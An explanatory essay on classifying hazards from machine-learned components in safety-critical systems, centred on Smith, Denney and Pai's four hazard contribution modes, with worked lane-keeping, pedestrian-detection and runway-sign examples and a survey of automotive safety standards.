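# Expected performance in the safety analysis of learned components

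## Learned components and the evidence their development leaves behind

A learned component is one part of a larger system. Engineers produce it by machine learning, which means fitting a mathematical model to example data instead of writing out rules. One learned component might find lane markings in a car's camera images, and another might recognise signs beside a runway. Both sometimes give wrong answers, and their developers know roughly how often because they measured it before release. Safety analysts, who have to show that a system will not do unacceptable harm, therefore need to distinguish errors that testing had already shown from errors that nobody expected.

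*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) proposes that a component's performance is expected when it does at least as well in service as it did before release, on inputs that its requirements cover. Applying this definition depends largely on the baseline, which is the record of how the component behaved while engineers trained, validated, calibrated and tested it.

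### A sign detector on an aircraft

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the example of an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and software converts the video into the type of image that a deep neural network was trained on. The network, a model built from many layers of simple numerical units, marks each image as showing or not showing a "No Entry" runway sign. If at least six of twelve consecutive responses are detections, a further step confirms the sign and a braking controller alerts the crew.

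Pai counts image preparation and the twelve-image rule as part of the learned component, along with the network and its hardware. This choice of boundary affects any record of performance, because a network that misses one image in ten can be part of a component that confirms nearly every sign, provided the misses are independent.

The severity of a failure depends on how the rest of the system uses the component's output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a certification case study, describes one version of a runway sign detector that shows signs to a pilot. The pilot keeps watching and stays in control, so a failure has only minor safety effects. Another version feeds the decisions of an autonomous aircraft, and its developers may have to meet one of the two strictest assurance levels in aviation.

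Once training ends, the network in Pai's example no longer changes. It gives the same answer to the same image every time, right or wrong, and chance enters only through the images that happen to arrive. Pai therefore defines the model's probability of failure as the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong:

Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

The model's answer to input x is f(x), the correct answer is y, and 1_f(x) equals 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. An error rate therefore depends on both the model and the stream of inputs, so it can change when the stream changes even if the model stays the same.

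### Data in place of a specification

A conventional component has a written functional specification. For a learned component, the specification is a set of training examples, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Engineers rely on examples because nobody can write down, for instance, which arrangements of pixels make a "No Entry" sign seen through drizzle from 85 metres. Smith and colleagues repeat the remark that if someone could, machine learning might not be needed.

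A specification by example is always incomplete, since no one can collect every possible input. The National Academies point out that safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. Some learning algorithms do not readily behave that way. Examples can also specify something that nobody intended. Developers of a system for telling bears from dogs found that it was using snow in the background as evidence for bears.

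Learned components are also harder to certify. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) observe in a NASA report, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, that this tracing breaks down for functions like perception, where the data encode the detailed requirements.

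Engineers can write down the conditions in which the system should work, such as only on motorways, by day and in good weather. This statement is called the operational design domain. For a learned component, Agogino and colleagues take it to be the description of the component's inputs in its requirements. It guides data collection and defines the inputs for which a baseline can support any claim.

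### Training, validation and testing

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides development into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. For the sign detector, data management means gathering taxiway images, adding simulated ones where real ones are scarce or dangerous to obtain, and labelling each image with the correct answer. The team then splits them into separate sets.

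Developers choose a type of model and a loss function, a numerical measure of how far the model's outputs are from the labels. The learning algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the loss on the training set small. The algorithm does not learn some settings, such as the number of layers or training rounds, so developers try several candidates and compare them on a second set of images, the validation set. Because they reuse this set many times, a good validation score partly reflects their search for settings that score well on it.

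The third set, the test data, is used to evaluate the finished model, and Agogino and colleagues want confirmation that the training process never had access to it. The evaluation is meant to estimate the generalization gap, the difference between a model's performance on the true distribution of inputs in use and its performance on the training data. No one knows the true distribution, so the test set stands in for it. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test images match the taxiways the aircraft will encounter.

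Once the model is finished, engineers convert it into a form that runs on the aircraft's own hardware, which may involve removing unused parts of the network. They then measure its performance again to check that the conversion has preserved it. If the results violate the limits at any stage, the team collects more data or trains the model further. If the results stay within the limits throughout, Agogino and colleagues say the model can be expected to generalise, and that data gathered in use may later confirm this.

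By release, a careful project has produced a description of the operating conditions, the data sets and a record of how the team collected and divided them, and performance figures for successive forms of the model. A less careful project may have only one accuracy figure and no record of which images produced it, which is a much weaker baseline.

### Validation and calibration

"Validation" in "validation set" has a different meaning from the one engineers use elsewhere. Ashmore and colleagues explain in a footnote that validation in machine learning is the development team's frequent evaluation of the model during training, while in software engineering it is an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies the needs of its intended users. Engineers also distinguish validation from verification, which checks whether the product meets its specification. A sign detector could outperform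 every other model on the validation set and still fail engineering validation, for instance because its alert reaches the crew too late for them to brake.

Smith and colleagues seem to use "model validation" to mean more than picking the best candidate. For example, they count incomplete coverage of collision geometries, aircraft types and speeds as inadequate validation. A baseline in their sense should therefore include tests across the operating conditions as well as the scores used to choose between models.

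"Calibration" is more ambiguous because it can refer to four practices. One is tuning a model before release. Ashmore and colleagues write that developers evaluate a model during training to "calibrate the training algorithm".

Many models report their confidence in each answer as a probability. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives probability p are correct with frequency p. The National Academies give the example of a component that predicts where a pedestrian may be heading. When it assigns probability 0.99 to a set of destinations, the true destination must be in that set 99 percent of the time. Engineers correct the reported probabilities using a comparatively small amount of additional data, which should resemble what the component will encounter after deployment as closely as possible.

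In conformal prediction, a statistical method for replacing a single answer with a set or range of answers, "calibration" refers to a data set. Developers hold back some labelled examples, the calibration set, and score how badly the model's output fits the correct answer on each. They use those scores to pick a cut-off so that the resulting sets or ranges contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, say 95 percent on average. The guarantee requires later inputs to be statistically similar to the held-back examples. The method does not change the model itself.

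Sensor engineers calibrate the camera so that positions in the picture correspond to positions in the world. Pai's assumptions include a calibrated and stably mounted camera. If the camera is badly calibrated, a lane detector may misjudge distances even though its model is no worse than it was in testing.

The 2020 paper does not specify which of these meanings of calibration it intends. Smith and colleagues mention calibration alongside training and validation, as work that developers repeat before deployment. That fits tuning best and the correction of confidence almost as well; camera calibration seems the least likely reading. Suppose a component is wrong as often as before, but now with high confidence. It has departed from the baseline if the baseline includes a record of how reliable its confidence figures were, but it would look normal if calibration only meant tuning.

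### Hazards, failures and two kinds of error

A hazard is a state of the system with the potential for harm, such as an aircraft rolling towards a closed taxiway with no warning to a distracted crew. In civil aviation, the preferred term is "failure condition". To find the causes of hazards, analysts use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they go through the components one at a time, list the ways each can fail, and follow the effects upwards through the system. They also use fault trees, which start with one unwanted event and work down through "and" and "or" connections to the basic events that could produce it. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

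Pai draws a fault tree for the missing or false runway alert. Such trees conventionally leave out mistakes in software logic, because aviation guidelines control software through the rigour of its development and avoid giving it a failure probability. Pai acknowledges that he departs from this convention by including the learned component as a basic event, which represents insufficient performance rather than a hardware breakdown. He justifies this with the formula above, since a fixed model facing random inputs has a long-run rate of wrong answers that a fault tree can use.

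*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the older vocabulary on which these methods rest. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. For example, a programming mistake in the braking controller is a fault that lies dormant until a particular input activates it. The controller then stores a wrong value, which is an error. No failure follows if the program overwrites the value before using it or a redundant channel masks it. If the value does suppress the alert, the controller has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the warning system that depends on it. A fault in one component can thus lead to failures in others.

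Smith and colleagues use "error" differently, to mean the distance between a component's output and a reference value, which is either the true answer or the best value according to the function that training optimised. Suppose a lane detector puts a marking 1.9 metres away when the true distance is 1.8 metres, and the requirement allows a deviation of 0.2 metres. The output has an error of 0.1 metres, but the component has not failed, and its service is correct in the classical vocabulary. The two senses of error coincide only when the deviation exceeds what the requirement allows.

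Pai's formula, by contrast, counts every incorrect response as a failure. That suits a yes-or-no detector, because each answer is either right or wrong. The formula would count almost every distance estimate as a failure, since hardly any would be exactly right.

### Dataset shift

A baseline describes a model's performance on its development inputs, so how useful it is in operation depends on whether the inputs there are similar. Dataset shift is a difference between development and operation in the joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of encountering input x together with correct answer y. This distribution can be factored as p(y | x) p(x) or as p(x | y) p(y), and the usual forms of shift are changes in one factor while the other stays the same.

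In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for any given input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images are darker and have different contrast, but the correct label for a sign is the same.

Prior shift, also called label shift or target shift, is a change in the frequencies of the answers, p(y), while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. The National Academies describe a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then installed where the mix of patients is very different. This is prior shift if the diseases look the same on scans in both places and only their frequencies differ. Prior shift can raise the error rate because training tends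 to improve accuracy on common cases by allowing more mistakes on rare ones, and the cases that were rare in training may now be common.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input. If an aviation authority gave an existing sign a new meaning, the camera would produce the same images, but some answers that used to be correct would be wrong. Smith and colleagues define concept shift more broadly, as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Under that definition, every covariate shift would also be a concept shift, so the narrower definition is more useful.

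A real change can fall into more than one of these categories. When a detector is moved to a darker airport with more "No Entry" signs, both its inputs and the frequency of each sign change. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too narrow for common tasks, and studies a form of shift that includes both.

Distribution shift can occur even inside the operational design domain. Agogino and colleagues treat all inputs consistent with the domain as in-distribution by definition, because developers sample their data according to it. The National Academies start from the data actually collected, so if the training set covers some part of the domain poorly, performance will drop when the system operates there. The second view is safer for a baseline because engineers measured the component on the images they had,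 which may be fewer and more alike than those the domain allows.

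## The definition of expected performance and the four hazard contribution modes

Smith and colleagues presented their proposal in New York in February 2020, at a workshop of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Smith worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Denney and Pai worked for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center. Their paper is nine pages long and contains no experiment. In it, they propose a way to sort the outputs of a learned component during hazard analysis and a template for arguing that the dangerous outputs are under control.

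### The definition and the two questions

Smith and colleagues first describe the expected performance of a learning-enabled component (LEC) as "simply the required runtime LEC output or behavior". They then tie it to results from before release, since engineers expect the component to be "at least as performant in operation, as it was during model validation and calibration". Its behavior in service should reflect the relationships between inputs and outputs that it learned before release. Some of those relationships are wrong, so expected performance can be accurate or contain error.

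Unexpected performance covers outputs, behaviour and system-level effects that nobody anticipated in operation or observed during model validation. The definition includes system-level effects because a familiar output can interact with another system function in an unforeseen way. According to Smith and colleagues, unexpected performance arises when developers carry mistaken ideas about the operating environment or the surrounding system into their algorithms and training data.

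For each output that can lead to a hazard, the analyst asks whether it was expected and whether it was accurate. The answers give four hazard contribution modes: expected and accurate, expected with error, unexpected and accurate, and unexpected with error. An output that cannot lead to a hazard belongs to none of these modes, no matter how inaccurate it is.

Hazard contribution modes differ from the failure modes that analysts usually list because they are dangerous by definition, whereas a failure mode may be harmless. They also need not involve any failure. They are meant to supplement failure modes and effects analysis.

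Smith and colleagues call an output "accurate" if its error is small enough. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, error is measured against the action with the highest reward. Accuracy in this sense applies to a single output, unlike classification accuracy, which is the share of correct answers over a collection of inputs.

### Five estimates of the distance to a lane marking

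A diagram in the paper shows how outputs relate to several limits. The reference value is in the middle, with accuracy bounds around it and the requirement's limits further out. A safety threshold marks where outputs become dangerous, and it can cut across the other limits. The diagram has no numbers, so the ones below are invented to illustrate it.

Suppose a car is 1.80 metres from the marking on its right, and a concrete barrier stands just beyond the marking. An estimate of this distance counts as accurate if it is within 0.10 metres of the true value, and the requirement allows an error of 0.20 metres in either direction. If the estimate is too high, the controller steers the car closer to the barrier, and analysts have found that any estimate above 1.85 metres could bring it dangerously close. If the estimate is too low, the car moves left, which is harmless while the space there is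 clear.

| Estimate | Error | Accuracy bounds | Requirement | Safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 m | 0.15 m | Not accurate | Met | Safe |
| 1.82 m | 0.02 m | Accurate | Met | Safe |
| 1.88 m | 0.08 m | Accurate | Met | Unsafe |
| 1.95 m | 0.15 m | Not accurate | Met | Unsafe |
| 2.05 m | 0.25 m | Not accurate | Failed | Unsafe |

The estimate of 1.88 metres is dangerous, although it is more accurate than the safe estimate of 1.65 metres. The estimate of 1.95 metres has an error of the same size as the estimate of 1.65 metres, but it is dangerous because it is too high rather than too low. If the component made similar errors in validation, 1.88 metres is an example of the expected and accurate mode. Both 1.95 and 2.05 metres belong to the expected with error mode, because Smith and colleagues group merely inaccurate outputs with failed ones. An estimate of 1.55 metres would fail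 the requirement but belong to no mode, because it would still be safe.

An engineer might object that the requirement in this example is at fault because it permits estimates that analysts know to be dangerous. Tolerating an error of only 0.05 metres on the high side would fix this if the threshold were constant. But the threshold may change because the barrier is present on one stretch of road and absent on the next, and a single tolerance would then be too loose on one stretch or needlessly strict on the other.

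Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they placed the safety threshold arbitrarily. In practice, analysts would start from a limit on the state of the whole system and work out what share of it applies to the component. Smith and colleagues also note that a simple range may not be enough. A classifier's outputs do not lie on a scale, so its limits may have to be regions with more complicated shapes. They leave the methods for finding such limits to others.

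*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) presents one such method, an evolutionary search for combinations of operating conditions and component behaviour that could lead to a hazard. Earlier methods looked for the boundary of one specific component, and engineers had to repeat the work whenever they retrained it. The 2023 method does not refer to a specific implementation, so its results could also apply to later versions. A monitor could use these results to warn when the system is operating near the boundary.

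### The four examples

The paper's example of the expected and accurate mode is a lane-keeping function whose developers left temporary and removed lane markings out of the training data. In service, the component detects a disused marking and correctly estimates its distance, and the car follows it into a neighbouring lane. Smith and colleagues remark that such roads can confuse even experienced drivers. They describe the general problem as an approximation of the system's safe states that is too broad and includes some unsafe ones. It arises when safety analysts have identified a dangerous condition, such as a sensor malfunction or unusual surroundings, but developers include too few or no examples of it in the data, or ignore it in the function that training optimises.

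The example for the expected with error mode is the same lane keeper on an ordinary road. Its sensors are slightly inaccurate, and more error comes from their position on the car and from the steps that prepare the images and combine data from different sensors. Together these errors make the lane appear farther away than it is, so a steering correction meant to keep the car in its lane takes it out. Deliberate tampering with the input could have the same result. The developers' mistake was to ignore how much error the safety threshold allows. They may have sampled the training data badly, chosen an objective that gives the threshold too little weight, or validated the model without covering the conditions that affect the threshold.

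In an aviation example of the unexpected and accurate mode, engineers use reinforcement learning to train a collision-avoidance function for an uncrewed aircraft, and the function learns to avoid some collisions by banking left. A human-piloted aircraft then appears head-on at short range. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. The human pilot does so, but the uncrewed aircraft banks left, and they may collide. Smith and colleagues still count the action as accurate because it maximises the reward. They expect this mode to arise where there is no ground truth for comparison, and from the same omissions that cause the expected and accurate mode. Dataset shift and inadequate validation are further causes; for instance, the training encounters might be unbalanced.

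In the last example, a detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against an equally dark background in poor visibility, so the car does not brake. In validation, the detector had good average sensitivity (the share of pedestrians it found) and good average specificity (the share of cases without a pedestrian that it correctly left unmarked). Smith and colleagues call this an edge case, a rare situation that validation can miss if it isn't comprehensive, and treat it as a special form of covariate shift. They assign it to the "unexpected with error" mode.

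### Prevention and recovery

According to the paper, there is little conceptual difference between the expected and unexpected modes in their effects on the system, and their causes overlap. The main difference is in what engineers can do about them. Expected modes may be manageable largely through prevention, whereas managing unexpected modes is likely to depend more on detecting the problem at runtime, recovering from it, and designing the wider system to contain it.

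Prevention takes place during development. To prevent accurate but hazardous outputs, developers can add the known dangerous conditions to the training and validation data and a penalty for those conditions to the loss function. They can then run robustness tests to check that the penalty has made the hazardous output less frequent. To prevent hazardous outputs with error, developers need valid safety thresholds, which they then build into the data, the loss function and the tests. A large error on the harmless side of a threshold would matter less than a small error that crosses it.

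Some preventive work also helps against unexpected modes. Smith and colleagues recommend a comprehensive description of the operating environment, data that are relevant, balanced, complete and accurate, and validation that suits the context. They add three kinds of protection for use in operation:

- runtime monitors that detect outputs beyond the safety bounds;
- mechanisms that disconnect a hazardous output, or the whole component, when a numerical measure of confidence in it warrants doing so;
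- redundant components of sufficiently different design, with a monitor that detects when they disagree.

The reasoning behind this division is plausible. Developers can add a condition to the training data only if they know about it, while a runtime safeguard can work without a list of causes if it recognises the dangerous result. However, the paper does not test the claim, and two of its own examples show how hard it can be to recognise that result. When the detector misses the pedestrian, there is no detection for a monitor to compare with a safety bound, though a second detector that works differently, such as one that uses radar, might reveal the miss. In the aviation example, a second component with the same reward function could well make the same mistake and bank left too.

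Smith and colleagues also mention difficulties with prevention. Adding diverse data is generally useful, but without care it can stop the learning algorithm from settling on a solution. Formal analysis of robustness may be of limited use against low-probability risks.

### The argument for the expected and accurate mode

The authors draw one argument pattern in full to show how these measures could support a safety case. They use Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical notation in which claims branch into narrower claims until evidence can support them. An analyst fills in the pattern's blank parameters for a particular component and hazard. If the component could contribute to three hazards, the analyst fills in the pattern three times.

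The top claim is that the expected and accurate mode of a named component is acceptably managed with respect to a named hazardous state. One branch requires the analyst to show, for each of the component's outputs, either that the output is not hazardous when accurate or that some mechanism masks its value when that value exceeds the safety threshold. The masking claim assumes that the system can detect when this happens. The other branch requires evidence that developers have dealt with each general cause of the mode.

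For the lane keeper, evidence in the branch on causes could include training images of removed markings and tests on roads under repair. In the branch on outputs, the developers might argue that the car compares the estimated lane position with a map and discards an estimate that would take it into the next lane. This check works only if the map is up to date, which is doubtful during roadworks. The assumption about detection makes that weakness visible.

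Masking an output is a runtime measure, so even the pattern for an expected mode does not rely on prevention alone. The paper's treatment of the two groups of modes therefore differs only in emphasis. A project team that left out runtime protection because all its hazards were "expected" would be misreading the paper.

Smith and colleagues say that they have similar patterns for the other three modes, and one that combines all four into a claim about the component's overall contribution to hazards, but omit them for lack of space. The combined pattern assumes that the four modes together characterise that contribution. They concede that this gives only part of the assurance a system needs, because a component's contribution often depends on other components and on how they interact.

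### Required performance and observed performance

The definition uses expected performance to mean both the required performance and the performance engineers observed before release, which can differ. Suppose a component must detect 98 percent of pedestrians. If it detects 99.5 percent in validation but only 98.5 percent in service, it meets the requirement but performs worse than it did before release. Another component that detects 96 percent in both settings would fall short of the requirement, even though its performance hasn't changed.

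A competent project would not release the second component, which may be why the definition does not separate the two ideas. The first case could easily happen. That component's miss rate has tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, so something about the inputs or the equipment has probably changed, and an analyst who checked only the requirement would overlook it. Comparison with the baseline is therefore the more useful part of the definition.

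Equating expected with required performance also creates a contradiction within the scheme. The "expected with error" mode includes failed outputs, whose error exceeds what the requirement allows, so these outputs cannot be what the requirement demands. The contradiction disappears if the requirement sets a rate, say no more than two missed pedestrians in a hundred, because a component can then meet its requirement while some of its outputs fail. But expected performance then becomes a property of many outputs together, while the modes classify single outputs.

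Gupta's (2020) summary of the paper, *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, leaves the comparison with requirements out of the definition. It describes expected performance as outputs, accurate or erroneous, like those the component produced in training, validation and calibration. This is simpler, but it drops the words "at least". Better performance in service than in testing would therefore count as expected under Smith and colleagues' definition but, read strictly, not under Gupta's. Gupta also finds that unexpected performance depends on an idea of normal operating conditions. He suggests that this idea probably comes from the system's specification and needs refinement before anyone can use the categories correctly.

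### One missed pedestrian and the miss rate

Suppose a detector missed 2 percent of pedestrians in validation. Its developers should then expect it to miss about 200 of the next 10,000. If it misses 200, its performance matches the baseline. Yet Smith and colleagues call the missed pedestrian in their example unexpected, even though they say that average performance in validation may have been good.

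The definition of accuracy applies to a single output and is separate from the success rate over many outputs. The definition of expectation does not make this distinction. "At least as performant" most naturally refers to rates, because a single miss can't be compared with a miss rate of 2 percent, but "not previously observed" can apply to one event.

In his later work on the runway sign detector, Pai distinguishes the two levels by treating each response as right or wrong and the probability of failure as a rate. One of his requirements allows the detector to miss a sign in at most one image in ten. At that rate, a sequence of twelve images contains 1.2 misses on average. One missed image is therefore not evidence that the detector has departed from the baseline, but a miss rate of three in ten over a long series would be.

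The same approach could resolve the pedestrian example if the baseline had a separate rate for people in dark clothing against dark backgrounds. Suppose the validation data included 100 such people and the detector missed 60. Another miss in those conditions would be an expected and frequent error. If the data included no such people, the developers would have no rate to compare the miss with and could fairly call it unexpected. Whether a miss is expected thus depends on how finely engineers have divided the baseline, even if the image and the detector's response are the same.

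An analyst is safest using "expected" for rates under stated conditions and describing a single output as consistent or inconsistent with those rates. A single output can still be decisive if it should almost never happen under the baseline. An example is a two-metre error from an estimator whose error never exceeded 0.3 metres in a large and varied test.

### Anticipated conditions that nobody tested

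Smith and colleagues class the component's response to the removed lane markings as expected, but they also say that these markings were missing from the training data. If they were missing from the validation data too, nobody had observed how the component would respond to them, so the baseline would contain nothing to support the expectation.

One defence of calling this performance expected is that the component found a marking and measured its distance, as it had learned to do. Another is that safety analysts knew of the dangerous condition. The definition of unexpected performance supports the latter, since it covers only what people had neither anticipated nor observed. Performance under a condition that analysts anticipated but developers never tested would therefore not count as unexpected. It does not clearly fit the definition of expected performance either, because there is no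 earlier result for the component to equal or exceed.

The pedestrian example is hard to distinguish from the lane example on these grounds. Dark clothing at night is at least as foreseeable as roadworks, and development covered both conditions thinly or not at all. The difference seems to be that safety analysts had identified only one of the conditions beforehand. A more thorough team might have listed both, and the missed pedestrian would then move from the unexpected group to the expected group without any change in the detector.

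In a safety case, a long list of anticipated conditions could make a component's errors look expected even if its developers had tested none of those conditions. Analysts can avoid this problem by recording separately whether the team anticipated each condition and whether it tested the component under it. An anticipated but untested condition needs a test, and the case for relying on prevention is weak until someone runs it.

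### The choice of reference

The lane example also raises doubts about the word "accurate". Suppose the removed marking is 1.80 metres away, the temporary marking that drivers must now obey is 1.20 metres away, and the component reports 1.80 metres. Its error is zero relative to the removed marking, which it found, but 0.60 metres relative to the temporary one. That is three times the tolerance in the earlier example, so by that measure the component has failed.

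Smith and colleagues allow either ground truth or the optimum of the training objective as the reference, and the two differ here. If people labelled every visible line as a lane marking, the component gave the answer that training rewarded. But that answer is wrong for the function's purpose, which is to keep the car in its current lane. Gupta's summary has a similar condition, since it calls these outputs accurate according to the system's specification.

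Banking left is likewise accurate only relative to a reward function that omitted the rules of the air for head-on encounters. In both examples, the component optimised an inadequate objective that its developers had given it. The accurate modes help identify this kind of mistake. Further training on the same objective would not help, because the model already performs well on it. The developers have to change the labels, the reward or the requirement.

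An analyst has to name the reference each time to apply the modes consistently, because the same estimate can be accurate with respect to the training labels but in error with respect to the lane in force.

### Comparison with desired and undesired outcomes

Smith and colleagues compare their modes with an earlier paper, Varshney and Alemzadeh's *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), which divides the outcomes of a system into desired and undesired. Smith and colleagues misdescribe it as dividing the outputs of machine learning this way. In the paper, an undesired outcome counts as a harm only if its cost is above some threshold. Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety in terms of both risk and epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to lack of knowledge), and they distinguish expected harms from unexpected ones.

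The two schemes therefore classify different things, outputs in one case and outcomes in the other. For example, an accurate distance to a removed marking is a good output by the standard of the training labels, but the lane departure that follows is an undesired outcome. All four hazard contribution modes can lead to undesired outcomes, so dividing outcomes into desired and undesired would not distinguish the modes. The distinction between expected and unexpected harms is much closer to Smith and colleagues' distinction, though it concerns the harm rather than the component's output.

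The thresholds also differ. Varshney and Alemzadeh use cost to separate harms from minor annoyances. Smith and colleagues set their safety threshold at the point where an output can put the system in a hazardous state, whether or not harm follows. A car that drifts towards an empty lane has crossed this safety threshold but may cause no harm.

The two papers largely agree on remedies. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose inherently safe design, safety reserves, fail-safe mechanisms and procedural safeguards, and Smith and colleagues consider these well aligned with their own measures. The 2020 paper adds a link from a component's output to a hazard, and from that hazard to an explicit argument about how engineers have dealt with it.

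### Stated limits and later use

Smith and colleagues present the modes as a guide to thinking systematically about hazards, and say that neither the modes nor their lists of causes and remedies are complete. The paper can only illustrate the effects on safety, because these depend on the particular component, its connections, the system and the surroundings. Smith and colleagues also hypothesize that the modes suit every type of learning. Their examples cover supervised learning, in which the training data include correct answers, and reinforcement learning. For unsupervised learning, in which the data have no such answers, they list sources of error but give no example of a mode.

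Few researchers appear to have adopted the scheme. In June 2026, Oak Ridge's publication record for the paper by Smith and colleagues showed only two Scopus citations. In a November 2020 summary, Gupta recommends the framework and asks to what extent industry practises such measures, but does not answer. So few citations mean there is hardly any published experience of using the four categories on a real system, though citation counts are a poor guide to whether an idea is sound.

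Later work on the same problem has not used them. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) cite other papers by Denney and Pai but not this one. They adapt hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in which a team of experts combines guide words such as "no", "less" or "part of" with properties of the system to identify ways it could depart from its design. They apply it at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the model. For an underwater vehicle that has to find its dock, they use "no action" to identify an erratic trajectory due to missing sensor data, and "wrong label" to identify low prediction accuracy.

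As Qi and colleagues explain, HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the design intent. The expected and accurate mode is for hazards in which the component may do exactly what its developers designed it to do. If the design intent for the lane keeper is "measure the distance to a lane marking", correctly measuring the distance to a removed marking is not a deviation, and a HAZOP team could miss the hazard. The team would have a better chance of finding it if the intent were "measure the distance to the marking that currently applies".

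## How safety standards and laws treat errors that testing has already shown

A learned component will generally produce some errors even when it works exactly as built. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) traces some of these errors to the learning process. The white paper came from a working group of engineers and researchers from organizations including Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF.

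Developers want a function that gives the right answer to every input, but nobody knows that function. The type of model they choose may be unable to reproduce it, and the shortfall is called the approximation error. The training data are a sample of the possible inputs, so the best model for those data may differ from the best model for all inputs, and this difference is the estimation error. The training algorithm may also stop before it finds the best model for the data, which leaves an optimization error.

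Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, also discuss the Bayes error, which remains even for the best possible classifier. It arises when the correct answer is itself uncertain, for example because two people label the same blurred image differently. They note that engineers can sometimes argue that conventional safety-critical software is possibly perfect, but they doubt that anyone could argue this for a learned model in a real application, because its failures are too easy to find.

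When a test of ordinary software reveals a wrong output, engineers usually treat it as a defect and correct the code. A team that applied this rule strictly to learned components would never release one. Standards and laws therefore need a different criterion for which known errors a system may have.

### Road vehicles: insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards that arise when equipment departs from its specified behaviour, for instance because a chip fails or a programmer makes a mistake. A pedestrian detector that misses people as often as it did in testing may have no such defect. The industry addressed this gap with ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from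 hazards caused by functional insufficiencies.

Some functional insufficiencies are insufficiencies of specification, in which engineers have asked for the wrong thing, such as a detection range too short for the roads the car will drive on. The others are performance insufficiencies, in which a component does not do its job well enough, such as an object detector that finds too few obstacles. Either can exist in the whole vehicle or in one of its parts. The lane keeper that correctly measured the distance to a removed marking would probably count as an insufficiency of specification, since its developers had not required it to tell removed markings from valid ones.

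An insufficiency has no effect until the car meets a triggering condition, a combination of circumstances that makes the component's output hazardously wrong. In the earlier example of a detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, the performance insufficiency is the detector's low detection rate for people who are hard to see. The triggering condition is the pedestrian together with the dark clothes, the dark background and the poor visibility. The resulting output error is a false negative, because the detector reports nobody.

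The car then fails to brake, which is the hazardous behaviour, and the hazard is the potential for a collision. If the car fails to brake while the pedestrian is in its path, the standard's term for this is a hazardous event. A hazardous event does not always cause harm, because the driver may brake or the pedestrian may step back.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort the circumstances by whether they affect the camera image, whether a failure to brake ends in a collision, or both. The colour of the pedestrian's clothes affects only the image, the grip of the road affects only the outcome, and the pedestrian's presence affects both. Analysts can therefore assess how severe a failure to brake would be without modelling clothes, and include them later when estimating how often the detector will cause one.

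Czarnecki and Kuwajima also consider the standard's treatment of error too coarse for AI, because a single wrong output is often harmless. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, its camera takes ten images a second, and it needs 15 metres to stop. Its detector should first find a pedestrian at 40 metres. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one image, the car travels another 1.4 metres, and it can easily compensate by braking slightly harder. After eighteen misses in a row, only 15 metres remain, and after another miss the car cannot stop in time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose that analysts identify the hazardous patterns of errors over time and limit how often each pattern may occur. A baseline that contains only the share of missed images would be of little use for this, since it does not distinguish isolated misses from long runs.

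### Acceptable risk under ISO 21448

Once a team has identified a hazard, ISO 21448 requires the team to set acceptance criteria for the risk. The team then looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause the hazard, estimates how likely they are to do so, and compares the result with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the team must change the system. Otherwise it tests the system in known dangerous scenarios and searches for others. It evaluates the remaining risk before release and continues to look for problems once the cars are on the road.

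Under this process, if tests show that the detector misses many people in dark clothing, the team can estimate the risk more accurately, but the acceptance criteria do not loosen because an error is already known. The standard distinguishes known from unknown dangerous scenarios but, as with Smith and colleagues' expected and unexpected modes, this mainly affects what engineers do next. They can test a known scenario directly but must first find an unknown one.

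Under this process, analysts can also accept very common errors. If a hazard would injure nobody or the people involved could easily control it, they may judge the risk reasonable without examining what causes the hazard. For example, they could accept a detector that often mistakes a roadside bin for a pedestrian if the only effect were a brief warning light, but not if the mistake made the car brake hard in front of a lorry.

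ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in an AI element. A missed pedestrian would be an output insufficiency if the model had not learned to recognise similar pedestrians, and a random hardware error if a processor fault had corrupted the result.

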